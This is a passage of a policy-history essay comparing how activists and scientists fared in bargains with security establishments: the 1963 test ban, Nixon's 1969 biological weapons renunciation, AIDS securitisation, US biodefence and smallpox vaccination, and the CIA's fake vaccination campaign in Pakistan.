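The treaty achieved most of what parents had wanted. The United States and the Soviet Union never tested in the atmosphere again, although France did so until 1974 and China until 1980. Worldwide, the average person's yearly radiation dose from fallout peaked in 1963 at about 0.11 millisieverts, roughly a twentieth of the dose from natural sources. By 2000 the fallout dose had dropped to about 5 per cent of its peak. There were some accidents, including an underground test in Nevada in December 1970 that sent a radioactive cloud thousands of feet into the air.

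Some of this improvement might have come without a treaty, since both governments had already paused their atmospheric tests when they signed it. But the previous pause had lasted less than three years and ended with the Soviet Union exploding the most powerful bomb ever tested. The treaty made the second pause permanent. The National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, reasonably calls the treaty "a significant international public health success".

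The treaty did not reduce testing. The United States held about 24 tests a year from 1951 to 1958 (188 in total) and about 45 a year from 1964 to 1970 (314 in total). It had held 96 in 1962 alone, but more than half of those were already underground. In 1971 Carl Walske, a Department of Defense official, said that without the tests since 1963, the new Poseidon and Minuteman III missiles might have been only "a fraction as effective". Both missiles carried several warheads that could hit separate targets, which made the arms race more dangerous.

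The National Security Archive argues that the treaty helped the superpowers develop weapons by making underground tests routine. This probably gives the treaty too much blame, because without it both countries would have tested underground and in the air. But the safeguards included a promise to the Senate to test vigorously, which made it harder for a later president to cut back. SANE and the women's groups also lost much of their audience once the milk was safer. After 1963, supporters of a complete ban could no longer use the fear of fallout to reach millions of people who had no opinion on warhead design.

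### The same bargain in 2010

President Barack Obama made a similar deal over New START, a treaty that limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each. Military leaders supported the treaty. Republican senators, led by Jon Kyl of Arizona, wanted more money for the ageing laboratories and factories that maintain American warheads. The administration promised about $85 billion for these facilities over ten years, and more than $100 billion for new missiles, submarines and bombers. The Senate approved the treaty on 22 December 2010 by 71 votes to 26. Thirteen Republicans voted for it, but Kyl, who had negotiated the extra money, voted against it.

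The limits expired in February 2026, but the modernisation programme continues. People who wanted fewer nuclear weapons therefore got fifteen years of limits and a new generation of weapons designed to last for decades. Some of the modernisation spending would have happened anyway because the old submarines and missiles were wearing out. But in 2009, when Obama was hoping to revive the complete test ban, the Congressional Research Service warned that people who wanted to abolish nuclear weapons might see stronger safeguards as a move in the opposite direction.

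### How Meselson reached Kissinger

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard molecular biologist, spent the summer of 1963 at the government's new arms control agency. The agency asked him to study nuclear weapons in Europe, but he knew nothing about them and asked to study biological weapons instead. In Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, an interview he gave at 94, he describes a visit to Fort Detrick, the army's biological laboratory in Maryland. When he asked the colonel showing him round why the army was making anthrax spores in a seven-storey building there, the colonel replied that they would be cheaper than nuclear weapons.

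Meselson thought this was the best possible reason to stop. He argued that the United States was powerful partly because few countries could afford strategic weapons, so it would be foolish to develop one that almost anyone could copy. An official could accept this argument without any moral objection to germ warfare, which made it well suited to the White House.

Meselson also knew Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, who ate lunch in a building next to Meselson's laboratory. Meselson later joined his seminar on arms control. After Nixon chose Kissinger as his national security adviser, the two men ran into each other at Boston airport. Kissinger asked what he should do about "your thing", and Meselson offered to write him some papers. Meselson also sought support outside the White House. The Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2012) notes that he had already encouraged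 more than 5,000 scientists to sign a petition against biological warfare, and he also testified to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee.

In July 1969 he and the chemist Paul Doty chaired a meeting of 29 biologists, lawyers and arms control experts in Massachusetts. Slater, president of the Salk Institute, which co-sponsored the meeting, sent Kissinger the results (Slater 1969). The group thought that germ weapons would "add nothing to our nuclear deterrent", but that a limited stock of chemical weapons in Europe might be reasonable while the Soviet Union had them. Michael Guhin of Kissinger's staff took part. That autumn Guhin briefed Kissinger on the options and on what each agency was likely to want, according to the Office of the Historian's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*.

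### What the Pentagon wanted in 1969

The review that ended the programme began in the Pentagon. On 30 April 1969 Defense Secretary Melvin Laird asked for an urgent look at chemical and biological weapons, partly because he worried about the Department's "public posture". Reporters and congressmen had been asking questions since March 1968, when thousands of sheep died in Utah after the army tested nerve gas nearby. In *National Security Study Memorandum 59*, Kissinger (1969) ordered the agencies to study the whole subject, including how useful the weapons were and whether the United States should join the Geneva Protocol, a 1925 treaty against using them in war.

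Laird told his staff that summer to stop using the term "CBW", short for chemical and biological warfare, because it lumped together two separate programmes. He probably also wanted to protect the chemical weapons. If the public thought of nerve gas and germs as one thing, anger about either could lead the armed forces to lose both. Separating them allowed Laird to give up the germ weapons and defend the chemical ones.

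The Joint Chiefs also wanted to keep an offensive biological weapons programme. Meselson thinks they dislike giving up anything, in case it sets a precedent. In *Kissinger*, an email to the historian Niall Ferguson, Meselson (2010) gives Kissinger much of the credit for Nixon's decision to renounce the programme. Kissinger made each agency argue for and against every option, whatever its own preference, so the Chiefs could not keep the case for renunciation from reaching Nixon.

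Nixon announced his decision on 25 November. *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (National Security Council, 1969) stated that the United States would renounce all biological warfare, dispose of its stocks and do only defensive research. It allowed research into "offensive aspects" where defence required it, and this exception mattered more when biodefence budgets grew after 2001. The armed forces kept their chemical weapons for retaliation, though Nixon renounced their first use. He exempted tear gas and herbicides, which American troops were using in Vietnam. The memorandum also abolished the term "CBW", as Laird had wanted.

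Nixon had several reasons to give up biological weapons. He told his speechwriter William Safire that he would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons, so germs added nothing to deterrence. He could also look like a peacemaker during an unpopular war. Kissinger valued the lack of publicity before the announcement. In a telephone call that evening, recorded in a transcript filed with Slater's letter, he told Meselson that they had done it "quietly", which made it hard for opponents to organise.

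### The argument over toxins

Nixon had not said whether the ban covered toxins, the poisons that some living things produce. Chemists might be able to synthesize some of them, so the Chiefs wanted to count toxins as chemical weapons and keep them. Laird wanted to keep only synthetic ones, and the State Department wanted to give up all of them. Meselson (1970), in *What Policy for Toxins?*, argued that the United States would lose nothing important by treating toxins as biological weapons.

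Nixon agreed in February 1970. Meselson says Kissinger later told him that only one section of his paper had mattered to the president. It borrowed a line from a Washington Post editorial that asked how Nixon could renounce nerve gas "only to accept botulism", and warned that his credibility was at stake. Meselson may be overestimating his influence. His wife, the sociologist Jeanne Guillemin, wrote in *Trip Notes*, after the couple had lunch with Kissinger in 2002, that Kissinger did not remember the night of the toxin decision. He did remember that Nixon had needed no persuading to ban biological weapons, because it was "an easy issue". Meselson's paper probably swayed the smaller decision on toxins, after Nixon had already made the main decision to ban biological weapons.

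### A treaty without inspectors

Britain had proposed a treaty against biological weapons in 1969, and Nixon's announcement supported its aims. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in 1975. It bans developing, producing and stockpiling the weapons, but it has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto.

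The Soviet Union signed the Convention and then greatly expanded its own programme in secret, employing tens of thousands of people, many of them in institutes that claimed to do civilian research. In April and May 1979 between 66 and 300 people died of anthrax in the city of Sverdlovsk. Statecraft's *How to Catch a Lab Leak* describes how the authorities seized doctors' records and blamed contaminated meat. The CIA asked Meselson for help, and for years he thought the meat story was plausible. He changed his mind after a team he led visited the city in 1992 and found that most victims had been downwind of a military laboratory on the same day. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted that year that the Soviet programme had broken the treaty.

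Nixon ended the American programme before there was a treaty, for reasons that held whatever Moscow did, so the Soviet programme doesn't show that he made a mistake. But for about twenty years, anyone who expected the Convention to protect the public from Soviet biological weapons was wrong.

### Does the price depend on the weapon's value?

One explanation for these outcomes is that the armed forces readily give up what they value little and demand a lot in return for what they value highly. The 1969 decisions are a good test, because the same president made them on the same day after a single review. Nixon gave up biological weapons, for which nuclear weapons were a substitute. He kept nerve gas, which the army stored in Germany to deter the Soviet Union, and he exempted the tear gas and herbicides that American troops were using in Vietnam. Kissinger told Meselson that no major decision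 on those two was likely until the war was over. In April 1975, two years after the last American combat troops had left Vietnam, President Ford renounced most first use of both in war.

The safeguards of 1963 also became cheaper as the military need declined. Ford relaxed the requirement to be ready for atmospheric tests after underground testing proved a good substitute. In 1977, when the armed forces still relied on underground tests, the Chiefs told the defense secretary that a complete ban was not in the country's interest (Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Summary of JCS Positions and Statements on Nuclear Testing* (1980)). By 1999 the United States had gone seven years without a test and had a costly programme to maintain its warheads without explosive tests. The Chiefs supported a complete ban that year, with new safeguards.

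This explanation becomes circular if the only evidence that generals did not value a weapon is that they lost it. Germ weapons had some military use. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* says that Nixon ended the programme just as 25 years of work had "finally reached fruition". The Joint Chiefs did not consent to the loss. Nixon overruled them, and they did not think germ weapons were worth a public fight with the president.

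The Chiefs also had less opportunity to bargain in 1969 than in 1963. Kennedy needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve the test ban, and the Chiefs could help him win votes, but Nixon could end a weapons programme without the Senate. By the time senators voted on the Biological Weapons Convention in December 1974, the army had destroyed its stocks, and the Senate approved the treaty unanimously. The Chiefs therefore won fewer concessions in 1969 partly because of the procedure, and not only because of the value of the weapons.

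### Presidents, publics and inspectors

Presidential will was necessary in both decisions, but it can't explain how far each one went. Kennedy wanted a complete test ban and got a partial one. Jimmy Carter also wanted a complete ban and failed to get any. Nixon cared much less about germ warfare than Kennedy did about testing, yet he went further. Military consent is not always enough either. In 1999 Bill Clinton had the Joint Chiefs' support for a complete test ban, but the Senate rejected it 51 to 48.

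Public pressure explains why governments took up the test ban and why they began with the tests whose fallout could be measured in children's teeth. It explains much less about biological weapons, because the public anger of 1968 and 1969 was mostly about nerve gas, which the army kept.

Verification is the strongest rival explanation for the partial test ban, because the Moscow talks on a complete ban broke down over inspections. But Nixon and the Senate accepted the Biological Weapons Convention although nobody could check whether the Soviet Union was obeying it. They could accept it because the United States had already decided it did not want the weapons, and would lose little militarily if others cheated. A country that cheated on a ban on underground tests might have gained an advantage in weapons that both sides relied on. Verification therefore seems to matter most when a weapon is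 valuable, which makes it hard to separate the two explanations.

### The five questions

| | Test ban, 1963 | Biological weapons, 1969 to 1972 |
|---|---|---|
| What did the smaller partner want? | Campaigners wanted an end to fallout and to all nuclear tests | Scientists wanted to end germ warfare, and many also opposed the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam |
| What did the larger partner want? | Kennedy wanted a treaty; the Chiefs wanted to keep testing | Nixon wanted credit for giving up weapons he did not need; Laird wanted to protect the chemical programme |
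| What did each get? | Campaigners got much less fallout; the Chiefs got 29 more years of tests | Scientists got the renunciation and a treaty; the armed forces kept chemical weapons |
| What did the smaller partner give up? | The complete ban, and with the fallout its best argument for one | Very little, since Meselson went on arguing against tear gas |
| Could it leave? | Yes, but it had no part in the bargain over the safeguards | Yes, but Nixon could have acted without it |

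Gamson would probably have counted the test ban as pre-emption, because the public got cleaner air but the movement had no say in the terms and then lost much of its following. Kennedy consulted Cousins about winning over voters but not about the safeguards. The renunciation of germ weapons was closer to a full response, since Kissinger sought Meselson's advice and Nixon did what Meselson recommended. Meselson's influence depended on his friendship with Kissinger and on Nixon already agreeing with him. Both men refused when he asked them to give up tear gas.

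## Public health as a security issue, 2000 to 2011

Meselson got the White House to listen by arguing that germ weapons were bad for American security, whether or not they were immoral. Around 2000, health advocates began making a similar argument about disease. AIDS was killing well over a million people a year, most of them in Africa, and health ministries there had little money to fight it. Defence and foreign ministries had far more money and easier access to presidents. Over the next decade, security fears helped bring in funding for laboratories and outbreak investigators. They also led to a smallpox vaccination programme that most of the intended volunteers avoided. During the same period, the CIA used another vaccination campaign as cover for spying.

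### AIDS at the Security Council

On 10 January 2000 the UN Security Council held its first session on a health issue, AIDS. Al Gore, the American vice-president, chaired the session. Speakers argued that the disease was killing the soldiers, teachers and officials who hold a state together, and that peacekeepers could catch the virus and spread it.

The UN Security Council followed with *Resolution 1308 (2000)* on 17 July. It warned that the HIV/AIDS pandemic, "if unchecked, may pose a risk to stability and security", but most of its requests concerned training, testing and counselling for peacekeepers. The Council expressed "keen interest" in further discussion of access to treatment for everyone else, but did not create a fund or require any government to spend money.

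Many scholars treat the resolution as the moment when AIDS became a security issue. Rushton, who studied how UN bodies talked about the disease, doubts this and finds that security never became their main way of addressing it. The resolution's wording supports him, because it avoided the phrase "threat to the peace", the finding that allows the Council to impose binding measures under the UN Charter. When the Council passed another resolution on AIDS in 2011, however, a United Nations (2011) press release used stronger language, describing the Council's earlier commitment as treating the pandemic "as a threat to international peace and security".

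### Who paid for AIDS treatment, and why

Spending on AIDS in poor and middle-income countries rose from about $1.6 billion in 2001 to nearly $16 billion in 2009, according to UNAIDS, the UN's AIDS programme. The largest single contribution was the President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief, which George W. Bush announced in January 2003 with a promise of $15 billion over five years. By the autumn of 2008 it was supporting treatment for about two million people.

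The security argument helped Bush's AIDS plan pass. Congress listed the danger to stability and peacekeeping among its reasons for passing it, and after September 2001 American officials worried more about weak states. AIDS activists and evangelical Christians had also been pressing for action. Activists heckled Gore in 1999 because the Clinton administration was opposing South Africa's efforts to get cheaper drugs. In 2001 an Indian manufacturer offered a year's treatment for about $350, when the usual price was more than $10,000, and Bush mentioned the fall in prices when he announced his plan. Evangelicals were winning over Republicans. Senator Jesse Helms, who had opposed AIDS spending for years, changed his mind in 2002, and Bush called the plan "a work of mercy".

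The plan's details suggest that these groups influenced it more than security officials did. In September 2002 American intelligence analysts had named five large countries whose growing epidemics mattered most to the United States: Nigeria, Ethiopia, Russia, India and China. The plan concentrated on fifteen countries, including Nigeria and Ethiopia but none of the other three. Most were African countries with high infection rates and little strategic importance. Congress also reserved a third of the prevention money for programmes promoting abstinence until marriage, which the military had not requested. The security argument can't explain where the money went, but it probably helped to get AIDS onto presidents' agendas and gave hesitant legislators another reason to vote yes.

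### Elbe's dilemma

Stefan Elbe, a political scientist at Sussex University, argued carefully for recognising AIDS as partly a security issue. He thought this would give governments a fuller picture of the pandemic, bring their response closer to the scale of the problem, and involve the armed forces, whose members were at high risk of infection and could infect others.

In *Should HIV/AIDS be securitized?* (2006), Elbe used securitization theory to set out the dangers of treating the disease as a security issue. Security language could raise awareness and money, but it could also move the response from civil society to military and intelligence bodies with the power to override the liberties of people living with HIV. Governments that acted out of national interest might lose interest once the danger to themselves seemed small. They might also treat soldiers and elites first, because those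 people keep the state running. Warnings about a threat to the world were also hard to reconcile with activists' years of work persuading the public that a neighbour with HIV was no threat. Elbe concluded that the theory could not determine whether the gains were worth the risks, but that advocates who knew the risks could reduce them.

Resolution 1308 shows some sign of the bias towards soldiers, since it asked governments to plan testing and treatment for their peacekeeping personnel. But Bush's plan worked mostly through civilian agencies and clinics and treated ordinary patients, so the worst of what Elbe feared did not happen there. A likely explanation is Rushton's finding that the security frame never became dominant, which limited the damage it could do.

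One proposed way to avoid the dilemma is to reserve the security label for diseases that spread quickly, but this would exclude AIDS, which has killed tens of millions of people, though it takes years to kill. Selgelid and Enemark consider this restriction in *Infectious Diseases, Security and Ethics* because governments may suspend ordinary rights in the name of security, and because the label loses its force if people use it for everything.

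### The money after the anthrax letters

In the autumn of 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. Federal spending on defence against biological weapons rose from $1.3 billion in the 2001 financial year to almost $5 billion in 2002 and $5.6 billion in 2003, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The amount that went to the health department grew ninefold in the first year. Less than 2 per cent of the money went to preventing others from acquiring the weapons.

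Public health officials had wanted something like this for years. *Public Health Preparedness*, a report from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main federal public health agency, describes a weak system in which health departments lacked ways to track outbreaks as they happened, their communications were fragmented, and some communities had no access to essential services. The CDC's original 2002 budget set aside $77 million to help states and cities prepare for bioterrorism. After the anthrax letters, this rose to $940 million, and it passed $1 billion the following year, according to later CDC accounts.

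Scientists also benefited. *Expanded Biodefense Role for the National Institutes of Health* (Fauci, 2002) described a proposed $1.5 billion increase for the infectious disease institute Fauci directed, which would be the largest any of the national health institutes had ever received. The research would focus on a short list of likely weapons, including smallpox, anthrax and plague. These diseases killed hardly any Americans, though work on them could also produce general knowledge about immunity and vaccines.

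Other health advocates were already uneasy. Sidel, Gould and Cohen (2002), in *Bioterrorism Preparedness*, asked whether the government was co-opting public health, and warned that preparedness programmes could weaken prevention of more serious threats, such as emerging infections and pollution. Cohen, Gould and Sidel (2004), in *The pitfalls of bioterrorism preparedness*, added that the spores in the anthrax letters had been linked to American military laboratories. The United States had renounced germ weapons in 1969 but continued defensive research. The FBI eventually blamed a scientist at the army's biodefence laboratory, who died before any trial, and some experts still doubt his guilt.

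The critics' general complaint is harder to prove. Sell and Watson (2013) found that 88 per cent of the civilian biodefence money in the proposed budget for 2014 was for programmes that also had other purposes. For example, a laboratory that can identify anthrax can usually identify an unusual flu. However, Sell and Watson classified programmes by purpose, which doesn't show how much the programmes helped against everyday disease.

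In 2004 the government cut the state grants to pay for a new system for detecting outbreaks, according to a White House review. The review calls the programme's goals "essentially untestable" without an attack or another major emergency. Health departments therefore had trouble showing what the grants had achieved, and by 2009 their funding had fallen to $747 million.

### The smallpox programme

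Vaccination had eradicated smallpox by 1980, and only two laboratories, one American and one Russian, officially kept the virus. On 13 December 2002 Bush announced that the United States would start vaccinating against it again, although he said he had no information that an attack was imminent. The Institute of Medicine's *The Smallpox Vaccination Program* (2005) describes a plan to vaccinate about 500,000 health workers within 30 days, then up to 10 million health workers, police and firefighters, and finally any members of the public who insisted. Vaccination would be mandatory for selected military personnel and voluntary for civilians.

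In June 2002 the CDC's vaccine advisers recommended vaccinating no more than 20,000 people. In October they raised the target to 500,000, after what their chairman called a "back-of-the-envelope" calculation of about 100 people at each of the country's 5,100 acute hospitals. White House officials had reportedly suggested 500,000 before the advisers did.

By 31 July 2004 only 39,579 civilians had received the vaccine, about 8 per cent of the first target. The armed forces vaccinated more than 600,000 people over roughly the same period.

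The vaccine's risks were one reason for the poor turnout. It contains a live virus, related to the smallpox virus, that a vaccinated nurse could pass to a patient with a weak immune system. Doctors knew about that danger but had not expected the vaccine to inflame the heart. By the end of 2003 the CDC had counted 21 suspected or probable cases of heart inflammation among civilians. In late March of that year three vaccinated people, two of them civilians, died of heart attacks. News of the deaths frightened volunteers, although later analysis found no more heart attacks than doctors would expect in such a group. Weekly vaccinations fell from between 3,000 and 5,000 to a few hundred by the end of April.

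Cohen and colleagues blame the programme for several deaths, which is a stronger claim than this evidence supports. In the best-supported case, independent experts said that several vaccines given together, including the one for smallpox, may have triggered the death of a 22-year-old army reservist.

Turnout had been low even before the heart attacks. In 2002 surveys, most emergency staff said they would take the vaccine. The Institute of Medicine's *Lessons Learned from the Smallpox Vaccination Program* concluded that many changed their minds because the government never properly explained why the country needed the programme. It also found that someone, presumably at the top of the government, had "severely constrained" what the CDC could say. The head of one hospital group wondered whether officials knew of a new weapon and were hiding it. Others suspected that the programme was part of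 the case for invading Iraq, which began in March 2003. A Senate committee later judged the evidence that Iraq had smallpox to be weak.

Health workers also wanted to know who would pay if the vaccine harmed them. In January 2003 the CDC's director, Julie Gerberding, said that the agency would not delay the programme over compensation (PBS 2003). Unions objected, some states waited, and many workers did not take part. In April the workers won a compensation law from Congress, partly because the programme could not run without them.

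### Did smallpox draw staff and money from other work?

The best evidence is a March 2003 survey of local health agencies, reported by the Institute of Medicine, in which 79 per cent said smallpox work had harmed their other preparations for bioterrorism. The new grants were meant to improve those preparations. Some departments delayed childhood vaccinations, cancelled family planning clinics or cut services for mothers and babies. One county was struggling with a tuberculosis outbreak at the same time.

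The agencies that answered the survey were asking the federal government for more money, so they had a reason to emphasise the harm. State governments were short of cash that year and would have cut some services anyway. But government auditors separately found that the programme had heavily burdened state and local staff.

Each vaccination also cost much more than the $10 to $15 the CDC had estimated. Associations of health officials later put the average between $204 and $265, because clinics had to train staff, screen volunteers and watch for side effects. Even at the higher figure, vaccinating 39,579 people would have cost only about $10 million, a tiny fraction of the federal grants. This suggests the main shortage was of staff. A small department might have one or two nurses who could run a clinic, and it could not quickly hire more. Another $100 million arrived in May 2003, but one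 local official told Congress that her agency had already cut other work by then.

William Bicknell, a public health professor who favoured wider vaccination, thought the cautious critics were the real danger. In Relias Media's *Wise or ill-advised?* he dismissed the Institute of Medicine's advice as "non-preparation" and argued that vaccinating millions of people after an attack would be far harder than officials realised. He was right that a stockpile is useless without people who know how to use it. Using it required a trained core of vaccinators and a workable plan, but nobody showed that it also required vaccinating 500,000 people in a month. By July 2004 a government adviser was saying that emergency workers no longer needed the vaccine in advance, because the country had enough for everyone.

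### The CIA's sham campaign in Pakistan

In early 2011 the CIA suspected that Osama bin Laden was living in a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, and wanted DNA from the children there to compare with his late sister's. It recruited a Pakistani doctor, Shakil Afridi, who hired local health workers to give hepatitis B vaccinations. The vaccine was apparently real, but the team moved from a poor district to bin Laden's suburb before giving the first children their second dose. A nurse reportedly got into the compound, though it is still unclear whether she obtained any DNA. American forces killed bin Laden in May, and the Guardian revealed the scheme on 11 July.

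The health workers did not know they were working for the CIA, so unlike the American nurses who refused the smallpox vaccine, they had no chance to refuse. Pakistan's health authorities had not approved the campaign either. The Pakistani Taliban had long claimed that polio vaccination was a Western plot to sterilise Muslims, and could now point to a real case of a vaccinator working for American intelligence.

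*In Vaccines We Trust?* (Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann, 2021) measured vaccination after the July 2011 revelation. It used a household survey covering 18,795 children born between January 2010 and July 2012, and counted a vaccination only if the interviewer saw it on the child's card. Most parents who vaccinated against polio did so in the child's first three months. Children born after July 2011 spent that whole period after the revelation, unlike those born at the start of the year.

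Comparing these two groups alone could not separate the effect of the scandal from that of anything else that changed during 2011. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann therefore used each district's 2008 vote for an alliance of Islamist parties as a proxy for how likely parents were to hear and believe the Taliban. They tested whether vaccination fell more between the older and younger children in districts where that vote was larger. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the districts would have changed in similar ways without the scandal. The assumption is more believable because the districts did change in similar ways among children born before the revelation.

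For each standard deviation of additional Islamist support, a typical difference between districts, the share of children with a first polio dose fell by 5.8 percentage points. The share fell by 5.4 points for measles and the combined vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus. These declines equal 12 to 20 per cent of the average rates. The decline was 23 to 39 per cent between a district near the bottom of the range of Islamist support and one near the top. Polio vaccination fell by about three points more for girls than for boys, which fits the rumour about sterilisation.

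The number of vaccination campaigns followed the same trend in the more Islamist districts as elsewhere, so parents' refusals probably explain most of the decline in vaccination. Parents in those districts also became less likely to take sick children to qualified doctors. The study can't fully separate the effect of the CIA's scheme from that of the Taliban propaganda that exploited it. Because it compares districts, it would also miss any loss of trust that was equal across the country.

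Its finding on disease is less certain. The same increase in Islamist support was associated with about 0.8 more polio cases per district, almost as many as the average number of cases. But the data covered only 2009, 2010, 2011 and 2014, and by 2014 militants had banned vaccination in some tribal areas and killed dozens of health workers. Those areas were outside the main sample, though the virus could spread from them.

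The damage to vaccination seems to have faded among children born after mid-2012, perhaps because health workers had begun to bring in religious leaders who supported vaccines. In January 2013 the deans of twelve American public health schools protested to President Obama about the CIA's use of a vaccination programme as cover, and the White House later announced that the agency had promised not to use such programmes that way again.

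### When security money helps

Security money served public health best when it paid for something that health workers already needed. A laboratory or an outbreak investigator is useful whether or not terrorists attack. Even the smallpox programme had some benefits. When monkeypox, a related disease, infected up to 71 people in six states in the spring of 2003, trained vaccinators and vaccine were already available, and 30 people were vaccinated. But better equipment had not fixed the system's communications, and local officials took 13 days to tell the CDC about the outbreak.

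Security funding redirected public health work when officials in Washington chose a single disease, set a deadline and kept their reasons secret. Health departments could not weigh smallpox against tuberculosis because they did not know how serious the government thought the smallpox threat was. For AIDS, however, activists, churches and doctors had already made treatment a clear goal, and security officials had no rival programme. Pressure from these outside groups may have protected that goal better than any promise from security officials.

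### The five questions

| | AIDS | American biodefence | Vaccination in Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the smaller partner want? | Advocates wanted prevention and affordable treatment | Health departments wanted staff and laboratories for all kinds of outbreak | Health workers wanted to protect children |
| What did the larger partner want? | Stable countries and healthy peacekeepers | Rapid protection against a germ attack | Proof that bin Laden was in Abbottabad |
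| What did each get? | Millions of patients got treatment, largely through other pressure; the Security Council got action on peacekeepers | Departments got about $1 billion a year, then less; the government got few smallpox volunteers | Health workers got suspicion; the CIA may have got no DNA |
| What did the smaller partner give up? | Little, apart from some risk of stigma | Staff time and some routine services | Parents' trust, without having agreed to risk it |
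| Could it leave? | Yes, and it had other allies | Departments needed the grants, but workers could refuse the vaccine | No, because nobody had told the workers what they had joined |

Gamson would have counted the AIDS campaign as a full response, though its security partner deserved only part of the credit. The health departments also won both recognition and money. On smallpox they came closer to co-optation, since the government consulted their representatives in the summer of 2002 and then adopted a much larger programme than they had recommended. Gamson's test does not apply to Pakistan, where there was no coalition. The CIA used the health workers' reputation without asking them, and both the workers and the children they served were harmed as a result.
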